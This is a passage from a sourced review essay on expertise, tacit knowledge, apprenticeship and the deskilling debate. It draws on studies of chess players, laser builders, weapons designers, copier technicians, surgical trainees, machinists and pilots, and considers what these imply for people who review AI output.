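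In *The Future of Expertise*, Gobet (2018) objected that the Dreyfus model ignores decades of evidence. In research first published in the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot had asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move, and even the strongest searched through possible continuations. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet’s (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) replied that the model rules out calculation only "when things are proceeding normally", and that the brothers' book has a section on experts who deliberate because they are unsure. In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) answered that at least one of de Groot's three positions was perfectly normal, and the players had searched there too. He added that the book is inconsistent about whether experts calculate in unusual situations.

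In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) distinguished two kinds of deliberation. An expert facing something quite new falls back on rules, as a beginner would. In a familiar situation, an expert with enough time and a lot at stake may instead test an intuition or try to improve it. This distinction accommodates de Groot's chess players, but it makes it hard to test the original claim that experts normally act without thinking. If experts may also deliberate in familiar situations, it is unclear what evidence could show the claim to be false.

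The recognition-primed decision model avoids this difficulty because it includes analysis from the start. The commander recognises the situation intuitively, then deliberately imagines what his action would do. The model also better describes what a reviewer needs, since a reviewer cannot tell what to correct just from a feeling that something is wrong with a document.

### Intuition about AI output

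Kahneman and Klein were not writing about people who review the output of today's AI, so whether such reviewers can develop trustworthy intuition is mostly a matter of inference. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) applies their conditions to evaluating AI. It argues that medicine, law, intelligence analysis and financial risk assessment probably contain tasks that meet them, and that expert judgement is irreplaceable there. But Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the professionals who perform poorly, and Kahneman and Klein thought that both intelligence analysts and finance professionals get poor feedback on their long-term judgements. Even a lawyer with excellent intuition about contracts may have no special feel for the mistakes AI makes in them.

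Some AI errors leave cues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists outputs that break a rule of the field, disagree with a valid outside benchmark or fall outside the expected range. A pharmacist could recognise an impossible dose without knowing anything about the system that suggested it. Other cues, such as confident wording, can mislead. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of the answers that models had worded with certainty. Even for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was the most accurate in the study, the researchers estimated a nearly 10% risk that someone would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer.

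The way a machine presents a case may also interfere with how an expert usually finds cues. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, written lists of the features in them, or both. The lists were accurate but included irrelevant features. Trainee doctors did better if they read the list before seeing the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse. This gives some support for having experienced reviewers examine a case before they read a machine's summary of it.

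Reviewers also need to learn which of their approvals were wrong. If a program crashes immediately, they find out within minutes, but a clause missing from a contract may do no harm for years, and the reviewer may never hear about it. Feedback on wrong rejections is likely to be even rarer, because nobody uses the rejected output.

Two recent experiments show how much feedback can matter. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tried to tell AI-written texts from human ones. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial for those who received feedback, while those who received none did not improve. Finding mistakes in a text is a different task from recognising who wrote it, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to what a reviewer does. Participants saw the correct answers after receiving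 advice from an AI model, and within a few rounds they began to match their reliance to the model's accuracy. Outside the laboratory, according to the paper, people mostly ask such systems about things they do not know, and may find out much later that the advice was bad. A real test of Kahneman and Klein's conditions would need to follow professional reviewers over months of work, which neither experiment did.

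A workplace could even become wicked in Hogarth's sense. If a company counted an output as correct once a reviewer had approved it, its records would show that the reviewer was nearly always right, because the reviewer's judgement, like the physician's, would produce its own confirmation.

Cues learned on one model may not hold for the next. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that updates have upset users' expectations of a system and caused substantial drops in performance, which lasted until the users adjusted. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), retraining, a redesigned interface or a change in oversight procedures can also leave users with an outdated understanding of the system. Users may not notice the problem. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

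These findings suggest that a reviewer's knowledge of the work will stay useful longer than knowledge of a particular model's typical errors. A programmer may learn that one model often fails to handle empty files, but the next version may handle them and fail somewhere else. Knowing what a sound program has to do remains useful no matter who or what wrote the code. A reviewer's intuition about AI output therefore probably deserves the most trust when it comes from doing the work and seeing the results.

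That is a problem for people who supervise work they could not do themselves. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, think such people can develop a new kind of expertise in directing AI, which depends more on reflective judgement than on the intuitive flow of doing the work. But they fear that AI is eroding the entry-level jobs and apprenticeships in which people have developed that judgement.

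## Tacit knowledge and how apprentices acquire it

The disappearance of apprenticeships, which Rousse and Scapini fear, is a serious problem only if beginners cannot easily learn the same judgement elsewhere. If experienced workers could write everything they know in a manual, an organisation could end its apprenticeships and lose little. How much they can write down depends on how much of their knowledge is tacit.

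### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a wrong theory about it. He explained that she attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small movements without attending to them. If she concentrated on the movements, she would ride worse.

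Polanyi thought people recognise things in a similar way. Almost any description of a friend's face would fit millions of strangers, yet we know the friend at a glance. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film that showed him walking. Doctors also recognise diseases by details they may be unable to list. Medical textbooks describe symptoms, but Polanyi considered this knowledge useless until a student had learned to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance.

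Polanyi accepted that people can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words later. In experiments he cited, volunteers came to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Anyone could observe the right ones once they were pointed out. His more important claim was that instructions always leave a gap, which pupils have to close through their own efforts. This supports giving beginners practice more strongly than it supports giving them a master, because some pupils can close the gap alone, as many children do when learning to ride a bicycle.

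The British sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted tacit knowledge by the reason why nobody has put it into words.

| Kind | Why it is tacit | Example | Could somebody put it into words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone keeps it secret, or does not realise that another person needs it | A laser builder does not mention that a wire must be short | Yes, a piece at a time |
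| Somatic | It resides in the body | Balancing on a bicycle | Yes, in principle |
| Collective | It belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part | Using a language as its speakers do | Not in any way that Collins could foresee |

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins added that the three kinds usually occur together. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but deciding whether a loaf is good enough depends on the community's standards. All tacit knowledge feels alike to beginners because they acquire it by spending time with someone who has it. Learning something only through personal contact therefore does not prove that nobody could have written it down.

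### Laboratories that could not copy a laser

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, later known as the TEA laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories went about building their own. The equipment was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

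None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had gained people who had spent time at one. The person they learned from always had to have built the laser. Scientists twice told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built it.

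One obstacle was that the lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People with only a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they should be.

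Visits did not always solve the problem, because the builders did not know everything that mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. Another laboratory could not make them. Yet a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A newcomer who learns from an expert can therefore pick up needless rules along with the skill. Some laboratories also saw one another as competitors and answered only the questions that visitors thought to ask. One scientist said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

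Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists first repeated some Russian measurements of sapphire about 20 years after the originals. He attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

Collins's later categories weaken the conclusion people often draw from the laser study. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he wrote that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge had been relational. An instruction to keep the wire short, for example, would fit on a label once somebody knew to include it. In 1974 he had already noted a new article detailed enough to give scale drawings and part numbers, although a group following it had begun by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. He also warned that he had chosen an unusually favourable case, because the laser was too new for physicists to have learned much of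 the relevant skill in training. The study is good evidence that written instructions can leave out something essential without the writer or the reader noticing, but better instructions might still have been enough.

### Whether a skill can die out

Knowledge that passes only between people could disappear if a generation stopped practising it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this idea to nuclear weapons, which many people assume cannot be uninvented. The bomb's physics and basic designs are public and would survive. But they argued that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, the judgement of experienced designers might vanish, and their successors would have to reinvent part of the work.

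MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers relied on computer models but said they needed judgement to know which parts of a model to trust. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the study, reports that new designers worked with senior ones for about five years before they became useful and perhaps ten before they were fully trained. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

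The history of the atomic bomb offers a rougher test of the role of tacit knowledge. The first plans for Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, called for 43 people. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, but also because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard. The physicist Klaus Fuchs then gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain, which had sent more than 20 people to work at Los Alamos, took five years to build its own.

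Having plans did not make the job quick. But both countries also had to produce plutonium, and the British programme struggled to obtain skilled staff, so the delays do not show how much knowledge was missing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which counts against their view. They also concede that future bomb builders could learn from the nuclear power industry and might settle for a cruder weapon.

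American nuclear weapons laboratories stopped testing for about three years from 1958. They relied more on computer calculations, and towards the end some senior staff left. One interviewee said of the calculations that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the models had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. The laboratories seem to have grown more confident in the computer as they lost people with experience of its mistakes. But the evidence comes from the memories of people whose profession was threatened by a test ban. The size of the error also became clear only through a physical test, and nobody can say whether the designers who left would have caught it.

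### Newcomers who do part of the real job

Apprenticeship is one way to keep such knowledge in use. The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger described how it works in their 1991 book *Situated Learning*. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* explains that they saw learning as joining a community, which involves much more than receiving facts. They called this legitimate peripheral participation. The newcomer has an accepted place in the group, starts at the edge of its work and contributes something useful from the beginning.

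Lave studied Vai and Gola tailors in Liberia. According to C2 Wiki's *Legitimate Peripheral Participation*, an apprentice started by adding buttons or hemming cuffs, then learned to sew and later to cut the cloth. This reverses the order in which tailors make a garment. Apprentices handle nearly finished clothes first, so they learn a garment's overall shape before they have to make its parts. A crooked hem is also easier to fix than badly cut cloth. The order may also help apprentices notice omissions later, because they learn early what a complete garment looks like.

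Doing useful work is not enough by itself to teach an apprentice a trade. Artyom, in *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, sorts the apprenticeships in the book into four successes and one failure. The successes include the tailors and a group of Yucatec midwives in Mexico, who learned with little teaching. The failure was among meat cutters in American supermarkets. In some shops, apprentices did real work at the edge of the trade, wrapping meat, but from their machine they could not see the experienced cutters at work. These five case studies suggest that simple tasks prepare a newcomer for harder ones only if the newcomer can watch the harder ones and eventually try them, but they cannot show that apprenticeship teaches better than other methods.

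### Diagnosing a copier by telling stories

People go on learning from one another after their apprenticeship. According to Works in Progress, the anthropologist Julian Orr, who worked at Xerox's research centre in California, had begun studying the company's repair technicians by 1984. Xerox's manuals listed what to test and replace for a given error code, but Orr found that technicians solved the most baffling problems by discussing them. The most instructive parts of these discussions were what he called war stories, in which a technician described how somebody had worked through an earlier fault.

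Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, retell one of Orr's cases. A technician had a copier whose error codes did not match the way it was failing, so the manual's procedures did not help. He called in a specialist, who could not explain the fault either. The two kept trying the machine and told each other about similar faults they had met or heard of. A story might lead them to try a test, and the result might remind one of them of another machine. Gradually they worked out an explanation for both the codes and the copier's behaviour. The case then became a story that other technicians could use.

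Neither technician knew the answer at the start, so an apprentice could not have learned it from either of them. They had a large stock of past faults to draw on and knew the copier well enough to see that its codes were misleading. A beginner with only the manual might have kept replacing the parts the codes indicated. Once the technicians told their stories aloud, the knowledge was no longer tacit, and Xerox could in principle have written it down. But a manual writer has to foresee a fault, while the technicians could choose stories to fit the machine in front of them. Orr relied on observation, so his work does not show how often such conversations succeed or whether technicians working alone would have done worse.

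Drawing on workplace studies like Orr's, Brown and Duguid warn more broadly that people usually work quite differently from what manuals, training programmes and job descriptions set out, yet organisations rely on those descriptions when they try to improve the work. A manager who knew only the manual might regard talk between technicians as wasted time. An organisation could likewise remove a beginner's chance to learn because it isn't in any job description.

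### Trainees beside a surgical robot

Surgical robots seem to have had this effect. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, spent two years comparing how trainees learned traditional open surgery and robotic surgery. According to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours at five hospitals, then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 others.

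In open surgery, trainees learned by gradually taking on more of the operation. The senior surgeon needed extra hands inside the patient, so even a beginner was useful and had a close view. With a robot, the surgeon sits at a console across the room and controls the instruments directly. MIT Technology Review's *Robot surgeons are stealing training opportunities from young doctors* calls the trainees' former role superfluous. Some trainees had only five or ten minutes at the controls during an operation, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. Beane told the news service of UC Santa Barbara, where he taught, that they got "ten to twenty times less practice", or 5% to 10% of the usual amount.

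Trainees lost practice because the surgeon no longer needed their help, not because the robot operated by itself or replaced the surgeon's judgement. Some robots had a second console that let a surgeon share control with a trainee, but Beane never saw this happen. Much of the loss therefore came from how surgeons used the machine, and they might have avoided some of it. But letting trainees work with experts often costs money, takes time and leads to errors, as Beane wrote in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (The Conversation, 2018).

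A minority learned anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training, and they rehearsed on simulators and watched recordings of operations. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required. Beane warns that if this pattern spreads to other work, a shrinking minority will become extremely specialised and most will lose the skill to do the work well. Organisations, he adds, will not know how anyone is learning.

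The trainees were failing to acquire skill in the new technique, whereas most worries about automation concern skill in the old one. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether they could have caught a machine's error. Beane also relied on senior surgeons, rather than a common test of skill, to identify the high performers among the trainees he interviewed.

The successful minority of trainees complicates the claim that beginners learn beside experts, because some of their most useful practice took place with less expert involvement than the rules required. They seem to have most needed time at the controls, on operations hard enough to stretch them. Trainees who mainly watched an expert at the console learned very little. The successful trainees still depended on senior surgeons to let them operate, and patients bore any extra risk from the lack of supervision.

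### Other ways to learn unwritten knowledge

Researchers have recovered some tacit knowledge by asking experts about past incidents. In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 experienced neonatal nurses with the same kind of questions that Klein and colleagues used. The nurses' accounts contained 70 cues that had helped them recognise sick infants, and 25 of these did not appear in the medical research or training literature. In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge was relational. The nurses had not passed it on because nobody had asked them the right questions, and any nursing school could teach it once the researchers had written it down.

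A list of cues does not enable a beginner to recognise them. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) examined how nurses detect necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel infection that killed 20 to 40% of the infants who developed it. Its early signs may mean little separately but suggest trouble when they occur together, and nurses can easily mistake them for signs of an immature digestive system. A student could memorise every sign and still miss the combination, like the trainee who noticed an infant's falling temperature but thought he was only cold. Researchers also need experienced nurses to interview, so if a hospital stopped producing them, there would eventually be nobody to ask about the signs of a new disease or the effects of a new treatment.

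Simulation can supply some of the practice that a list cannot. A simulator can present a rare emergency many times and give immediate feedback without putting a patient at risk, so beginners need not get all their practice on the job. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) interviewed people about how they recognise sepsis, used the results to write realistic scenarios for nursing students, and asked leaders in sepsis care what the training should contain. It did not measure how much ward experience the training could replace. A scenario also contains only what its designers know. The weapons laboratories' models misjudged the effects of ageing, and anyone trained only on them would have learned the same mistake.

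Machine learning raises a different objection, because a model that learns from examples can pick up patterns that nobody has stated. Recognising faces was one of Polanyi's examples of knowledge that people cannot put into words, and software can now do it. Large language models produce fluent language although nobody gave them a full set of its rules, which Collins had treated as collective knowledge. Those rules are still not explicit, so the models' fluency does not refute Collins on that point, but it shows that a machine can acquire an ability that human experts cannot describe. AI assistants can also pass on some of skilled workers' methods to beginners.

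People are therefore not the only possible store of tacit knowledge, which weakens the case for apprenticeship as a way of preserving it. The case for having people who can check a machine is less affected, because a nurse who only responds to a model's sepsis warnings gets little practice at recognising a sick infant. Models also depend on what nurses record. Researchers have built models that predict sepsis in infants from hospital records, but these can take account of mottled skin only if a nurse notices it and writes it down.

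## What deskilling means and the dispute over whether it happens

A nurse who only responds to a model's warnings may lose skill. Since the 1970s, however, sociologists and economists have argued about deskilling mainly as a change in jobs rather than in people, because they wanted to know how machines affect workers' pay and power. Their findings bear on safety only indirectly, but the word and many of today's assumptions about it come from this dispute.

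### Braverman's theory

Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who had been an apprentice coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers under capitalism tend to take skill out of most jobs, and that machinery helps them do it.

A worker sells an employer a day's time rather than a fixed amount of work, so the employer gains by controlling how the worker uses that time. Such control is difficult when only the worker knows how to do the job. Managers therefore move the planning into an office and leave workers to carry out instructions.

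Separating planning from execution also makes labour cheaper, for a reason the English mathematician Charles Babbage gave in 1832. If one person makes a whole pin, the owner must pay someone skilled enough to do the hardest step, whereas dividing the work lets him hire a skilled person for that step alone and pay others less to do the rest.

Braverman drew much of his evidence from what managers and engineers wrote. The engineer who introduced numerically controlled machine tools at Renault, for example, wrote in 1967 that the technique separated intellectual work from execution. At a French coal-tar distillery, training a good distiller had once taken about six months. By 1949, continuous distillation and better instruments had cut this to three weeks.

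### Skill that rises and then falls

Braverman relied heavily on James Bright of Harvard Business School for his account of the effects of machinery, which Bright had studied from management's side. In the 1950s, Bright studied 13 of the most advanced production systems of the time, including engine plants, a bakery and an oil refinery. He ranked machinery on 17 levels, from bare hands to machines that correct their own actions, and judged what each level required of the operator.

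He found that skill requirements rose over the first four levels and then fell. A metalworker with a file needs dexterity. With a power tool he guides himself, he must also know how to adjust and direct it. Once the machine controls its own movements, the operator often needs less knowledge. At the highest levels, the machine inspects its own output and corrects itself, and the operator mostly patrols.

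Many people expected skilled repair work to make up for this. Bright found that one plant with 700 maintenance workers, including 80 electricians, needed only three or four competent electronic repairers per shift. Other plants, however, increased their maintenance staff substantially.

Bright's curve, which he presented as a suggested average, describes normal operation. He wrote that a truly automatic machine needs "no human assistance for its normal functioning". Bainbridge was concerned with what operators need to know when a plant is not functioning normally. A job that takes three weeks to learn can still require deep knowledge of the plant when something goes wrong once in ten years.

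Braverman overlooked this when he discussed chemical plants. The industrial sociologist Joan Woodward had argued that operators there no longer needed manual skill but still had to absorb a great deal of information and act on it. Braverman doubted this because employers paid them so little. But low pay is poor evidence about the skill operators need in an emergency, especially if emergencies are rare.

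### What happened in the machine shops

The historian David Noble studied one of Braverman's examples, the machine tools that cut metal parts. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) describes two ways of automating them that engineers developed after the Second World War. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's motions, and the machine then replayed the tape to make copies. Industry chose the other method, numerical control, in which a programmer turned the drawing into coded instructions, so a machinist no longer had to demonstrate the work.

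Noble thought managers' wish for control helped numerical control prevail over record-playback. After a demonstration of record-playback, one potential customer said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had worked on both systems at General Electric told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speed and output. But Noble reports that record-playback could not make the complex parts the US Air Force wanted, and that the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. With a subsidy that large, it is hard to tell how much the wish for control mattered.

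Managers had hoped to staff the machines with unskilled workers, but the work still took skill. Cutting tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so somebody at the machine had to notice problems and adjust for them. Some operators read the coded tape to catch errors in advance. Many companies that put unskilled people on the machines soon reversed the decision, partly because a crash could wreck expensive equipment. Some companies gave the work to their most skilled workers and paid them a premium, but kept the official job grade low in the hope that the machines would eventually need less skill. A researcher who looked only at job grades would have wrongly concluded that the work had become easier.

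In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan tool company, said he had never seen a shop adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He called the result the opposite of deskilling. Kuttner believed that small shops had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with survey figures showing that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of them, so Kuttner's experience may not have been typical.

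### The critics' case

In the 1970s, most observers thought that the United States had more skilled workers than jobs that could use them. *Is There a Skills Crisis?* (Handel, 1999) reports that sociologists moved in the 1980s towards the view that technology was increasing the share of highly skilled jobs. The sociologist Paul Attewell, a leading critic of Braverman, attacked the theory, evidence and methods behind the deskilling thesis in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), paying particular attention to the computerisation of clerical work.

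Critics complained that Braverman idealised craft work. Craftsmen and foremen made up only 11% of the American workforce in 1900, while farmers and farm labourers made up 38%, according to Adler (2004), *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*. Comparing modern jobs with a craftsman's therefore exaggerates how much skill the typical worker has lost. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman answered the charge of nostalgia in his introduction. He did not want to abolish modern machinery. He thought a small group of workers with engineering knowledge could run a highly automated factory and share the technical and routine work among themselves.

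Critics also complained that Braverman mistook what managers wanted for what they achieved. Even Noble, who shared much of Braverman's view of capitalism, thought he tended to make this mistake about numerical control.

The critics had the most data for their claim that Braverman overlooked new skilled jobs. Between 1900 and 2000, professional and technical workers grew from 4% to 16% of the American workforce, while machine operators and non-farm labourers shrank from 26% to 12%. Braverman had expected this objection and argued that such figures leave out the skills farm workers learn from experience, and count factory workers as semi-skilled merely because they work with machines. Adler sees some truth in this, but finds it very hard to reconcile so large a shift with an overall loss of skill. He adds that studies with independent measures of skill found no such loss, and almost all found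 a modest rise.

Braverman and his critics were partly measuring different things. Handel credits the sociologist Kenneth Spenner with separating changes within occupations from changes in how many people work in each. Braverman's best cases concern changes within particular jobs, while the census figures mostly concern the mix of jobs, so neither kind of evidence can refute the other. Vallas (1990), in *The Concept of Skill*, thought that theorists had been too quick to dismiss deskilling, given that the research findings "remain equivocal".

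In case studies, a change of job titles can also look like a loss of skill. *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988) criticised studies of clerical work for ignoring the variety within an occupation and the shifting boundaries between neighbouring ones. If a company started calling its most skilled clerks managers, for example, the average skill of its clerks would fall even though nobody's work had changed.

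### From touching pulp to reading data

Some changes replace one kind of skill with another, so it is hard to say whether skill has risen or fallen. Shoshana Zuboff, then at Harvard Business School, studied pulp mills that were introducing computer controls and described them in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Operators had walked the plant and judged the pulp partly by touch and smell. With the new controls, they sat in a control room and read measurements from a screen.

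Zuboff called the older ability action-centred skill. The new work required what she called intellective skill, the ability to work out from data what was happening in the plant. She thought operators would develop it only if managers trained them and let them use what they learned.

A screen can show an operator many parts of a plant at once and may reveal a trend that nobody could detect by smell, but it shows only what the sensors measure. An operator who has handled pulp can check a suspicious reading against the pulp itself. Someone who has learned only from the screen may not know what good pulp feels like, and would depend more on the instruments, which could fail as the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver did.

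### Four meanings of the word

In *What is skill?*, Attewell (1990) attributes some of the deadlock to researchers using very different notions of skill. Deskilling can refer to the skill a job requires, the skill a worker has, the mix of occupations or the worker's control over the work. These can move in opposite directions. For example, a machine shop might buy numerically controlled tools, keep its experienced machinists, hire programmers and forbid anyone else to change a program. The machinists would still have their skills and the shop would have added a skilled occupation, but the machinists would have less control over their work.

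| What might decline | How to find out | What happens in the machine shop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill the job requires | Observe the work, including when something goes wrong | Less cutting by hand, but machinists still have to notice worn tools and faulty programs |
| Skill the worker has | Test the worker without the machine | No change at first, though it may fade without practice |
| Skilled occupations' share of the workforce | Count the people in each occupation | Rises, because the shop has hired programmers |
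| The worker's control | Find out who may change the plan | Falls, because only programmers may do so |

Writing on AI often still mixes these meanings, even though evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, moves between lower pay, the fading of individual skill and the loss of an organisation's capacity.

### Which tasks the machine takes over

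*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) helps explain why the same technology can make one job harder to enter and another easier. It compares two American occupations whose routine tasks computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average inflation-adjusted pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. The number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, but their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

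Automation mostly took over the easier parts of accounting clerks' work, leaving problem-solving that fewer people could do. For inventory clerks, it took over relatively hard tasks, including working out prices and keeping records. The work they had left, such as counting and stocking, required little training.

Autor and Thompson turn this into a mathematical model. Each task has a difficulty *t* and each worker a level of expertise *e*, and the worker can do the task only if *e* ≥ *t*. A worker must be able to do every task in the job that isn't automated, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation. Pay rises if a machine takes over easier tasks, because qualified workers produce more, but falls if it takes over the hardest one, because less expert people can enter.

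The model assumes that machines take over easier tasks before harder ones. A job's pay can therefore rise for years and then drop when machines take over its hardest task, much like the pattern Bright suggested for skill. Real automation doesn't have to follow this order. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that software first removed much of the thinking from warehouse work. They expect the remaining jobs to require more expertise as robots take over the physical tasks.

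To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%. Employment tended to move the other way, as the model predicts. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because computers made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

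The method covers far more jobs than any case study could, but it depends on written job descriptions. These often differ from the real work, as Brown and Duguid warned, and tacit knowledge is the least likely to appear in them. A specialised word in a description also does not show that the worker has the skill.

New technology also creates new expert work. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that people in new kinds of work earn a premium because their expertise is scarce. But Autor and Thompson warn that the people who gain are usually not those whose expertise has lost value. For example, few factory workers displaced by automation became programmers.

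### What studies of jobs can say about safety

Most of this research measured pay, job content or control, not whether anybody could detect a failure. The model in *Expertise* assumes that nobody in the economy needs the expertise for a task once a machine can do it, which is a reasonable simplification for studying wages. The argument for human checks depends on the opposite assumption, that somebody still needs enough of that expertise to recognise a wrong result.

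The difference matters for accounting clerks, for example. Computers took over tasks including reconciling bank statements and identifying discrepancies. The occupation became more expert by Autor and Thompson's measure, but clerks may now get less practice at finding the ordinary errors that software could make. Alternatively, the difficult cases left to them may be better practice, and wage data cannot show which is true. Beginners may also have learned the trade through routine tasks, as the Liberian tailors' apprentices did by sewing on buttons. If so, automation could raise the skill a job requires and also remove a way to learn it.

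A workforce can become more skilled overall and still lose skills it needs. For example, a country can employ more engineers every year while one of its chemical plants loses the last person who knows how to run it by hand.

Noble comes closest to addressing safety, because he saw operators catching programming errors. He also compared two factories with similar computer-controlled machine tools. General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, did not allow operators to edit programs. If a program failed at night, when the programmers were away, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators had training in programming and routinely corrected the programs. A programmer there told Noble that the operator knew best, because he had to make the part.

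The comparison suggests that operators need authority as well as skill to act as a check on automated machines, since they may see an error but have no power to correct it. The evidence is limited, however, because the Norwegian factory had an unusually strong union, and the failures Noble described led to faulty parts and idle machines rather than accidents.

Labour statistics are an equally limited guide to how well people check AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude from experiments that people working with AI should concentrate more on specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the system, but they find little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far. Even an increase in checking jobs would not show that the people in them could find the errors.

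## Loss of skill among experienced workers: pilots, accountants and endoscopists

More direct evidence comes from watching experienced people work without automation. Researchers have done this with airline pilots and endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. An accounting firm did it by accident when it withdrew some software. Most of these people had once done the work without automation, so the main question is whether they lost skills rather than never acquired them, though the accounting case involves both.

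### Which skills fade fastest

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), the psychologist Winfred Arthur and three colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. They found almost no loss right after training, but an average loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of people fresh from training would outscore the average person after that gap.

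People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that call for accuracy than at tasks that call for speed. They kept more of a skill when the test resembled the conditions in which they had learned it. These findings suggest that the skill of diagnosing an unfamiliar fault when a machine fails is hard to retain.

The review concerns people who stopped practising altogether, whereas airline pilots have years of practice and still fly by hand for part of most flights. Arthur's results therefore suggest which of the pilots' skills are most at risk, but not how quickly pilots will lose them.

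### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator through routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew.

The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft by hand mostly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was or which navigational step came next. Some also had difficulty recognising that an instrument had failed, which is the skill people need most when they are supposed to catch a machine's errors.

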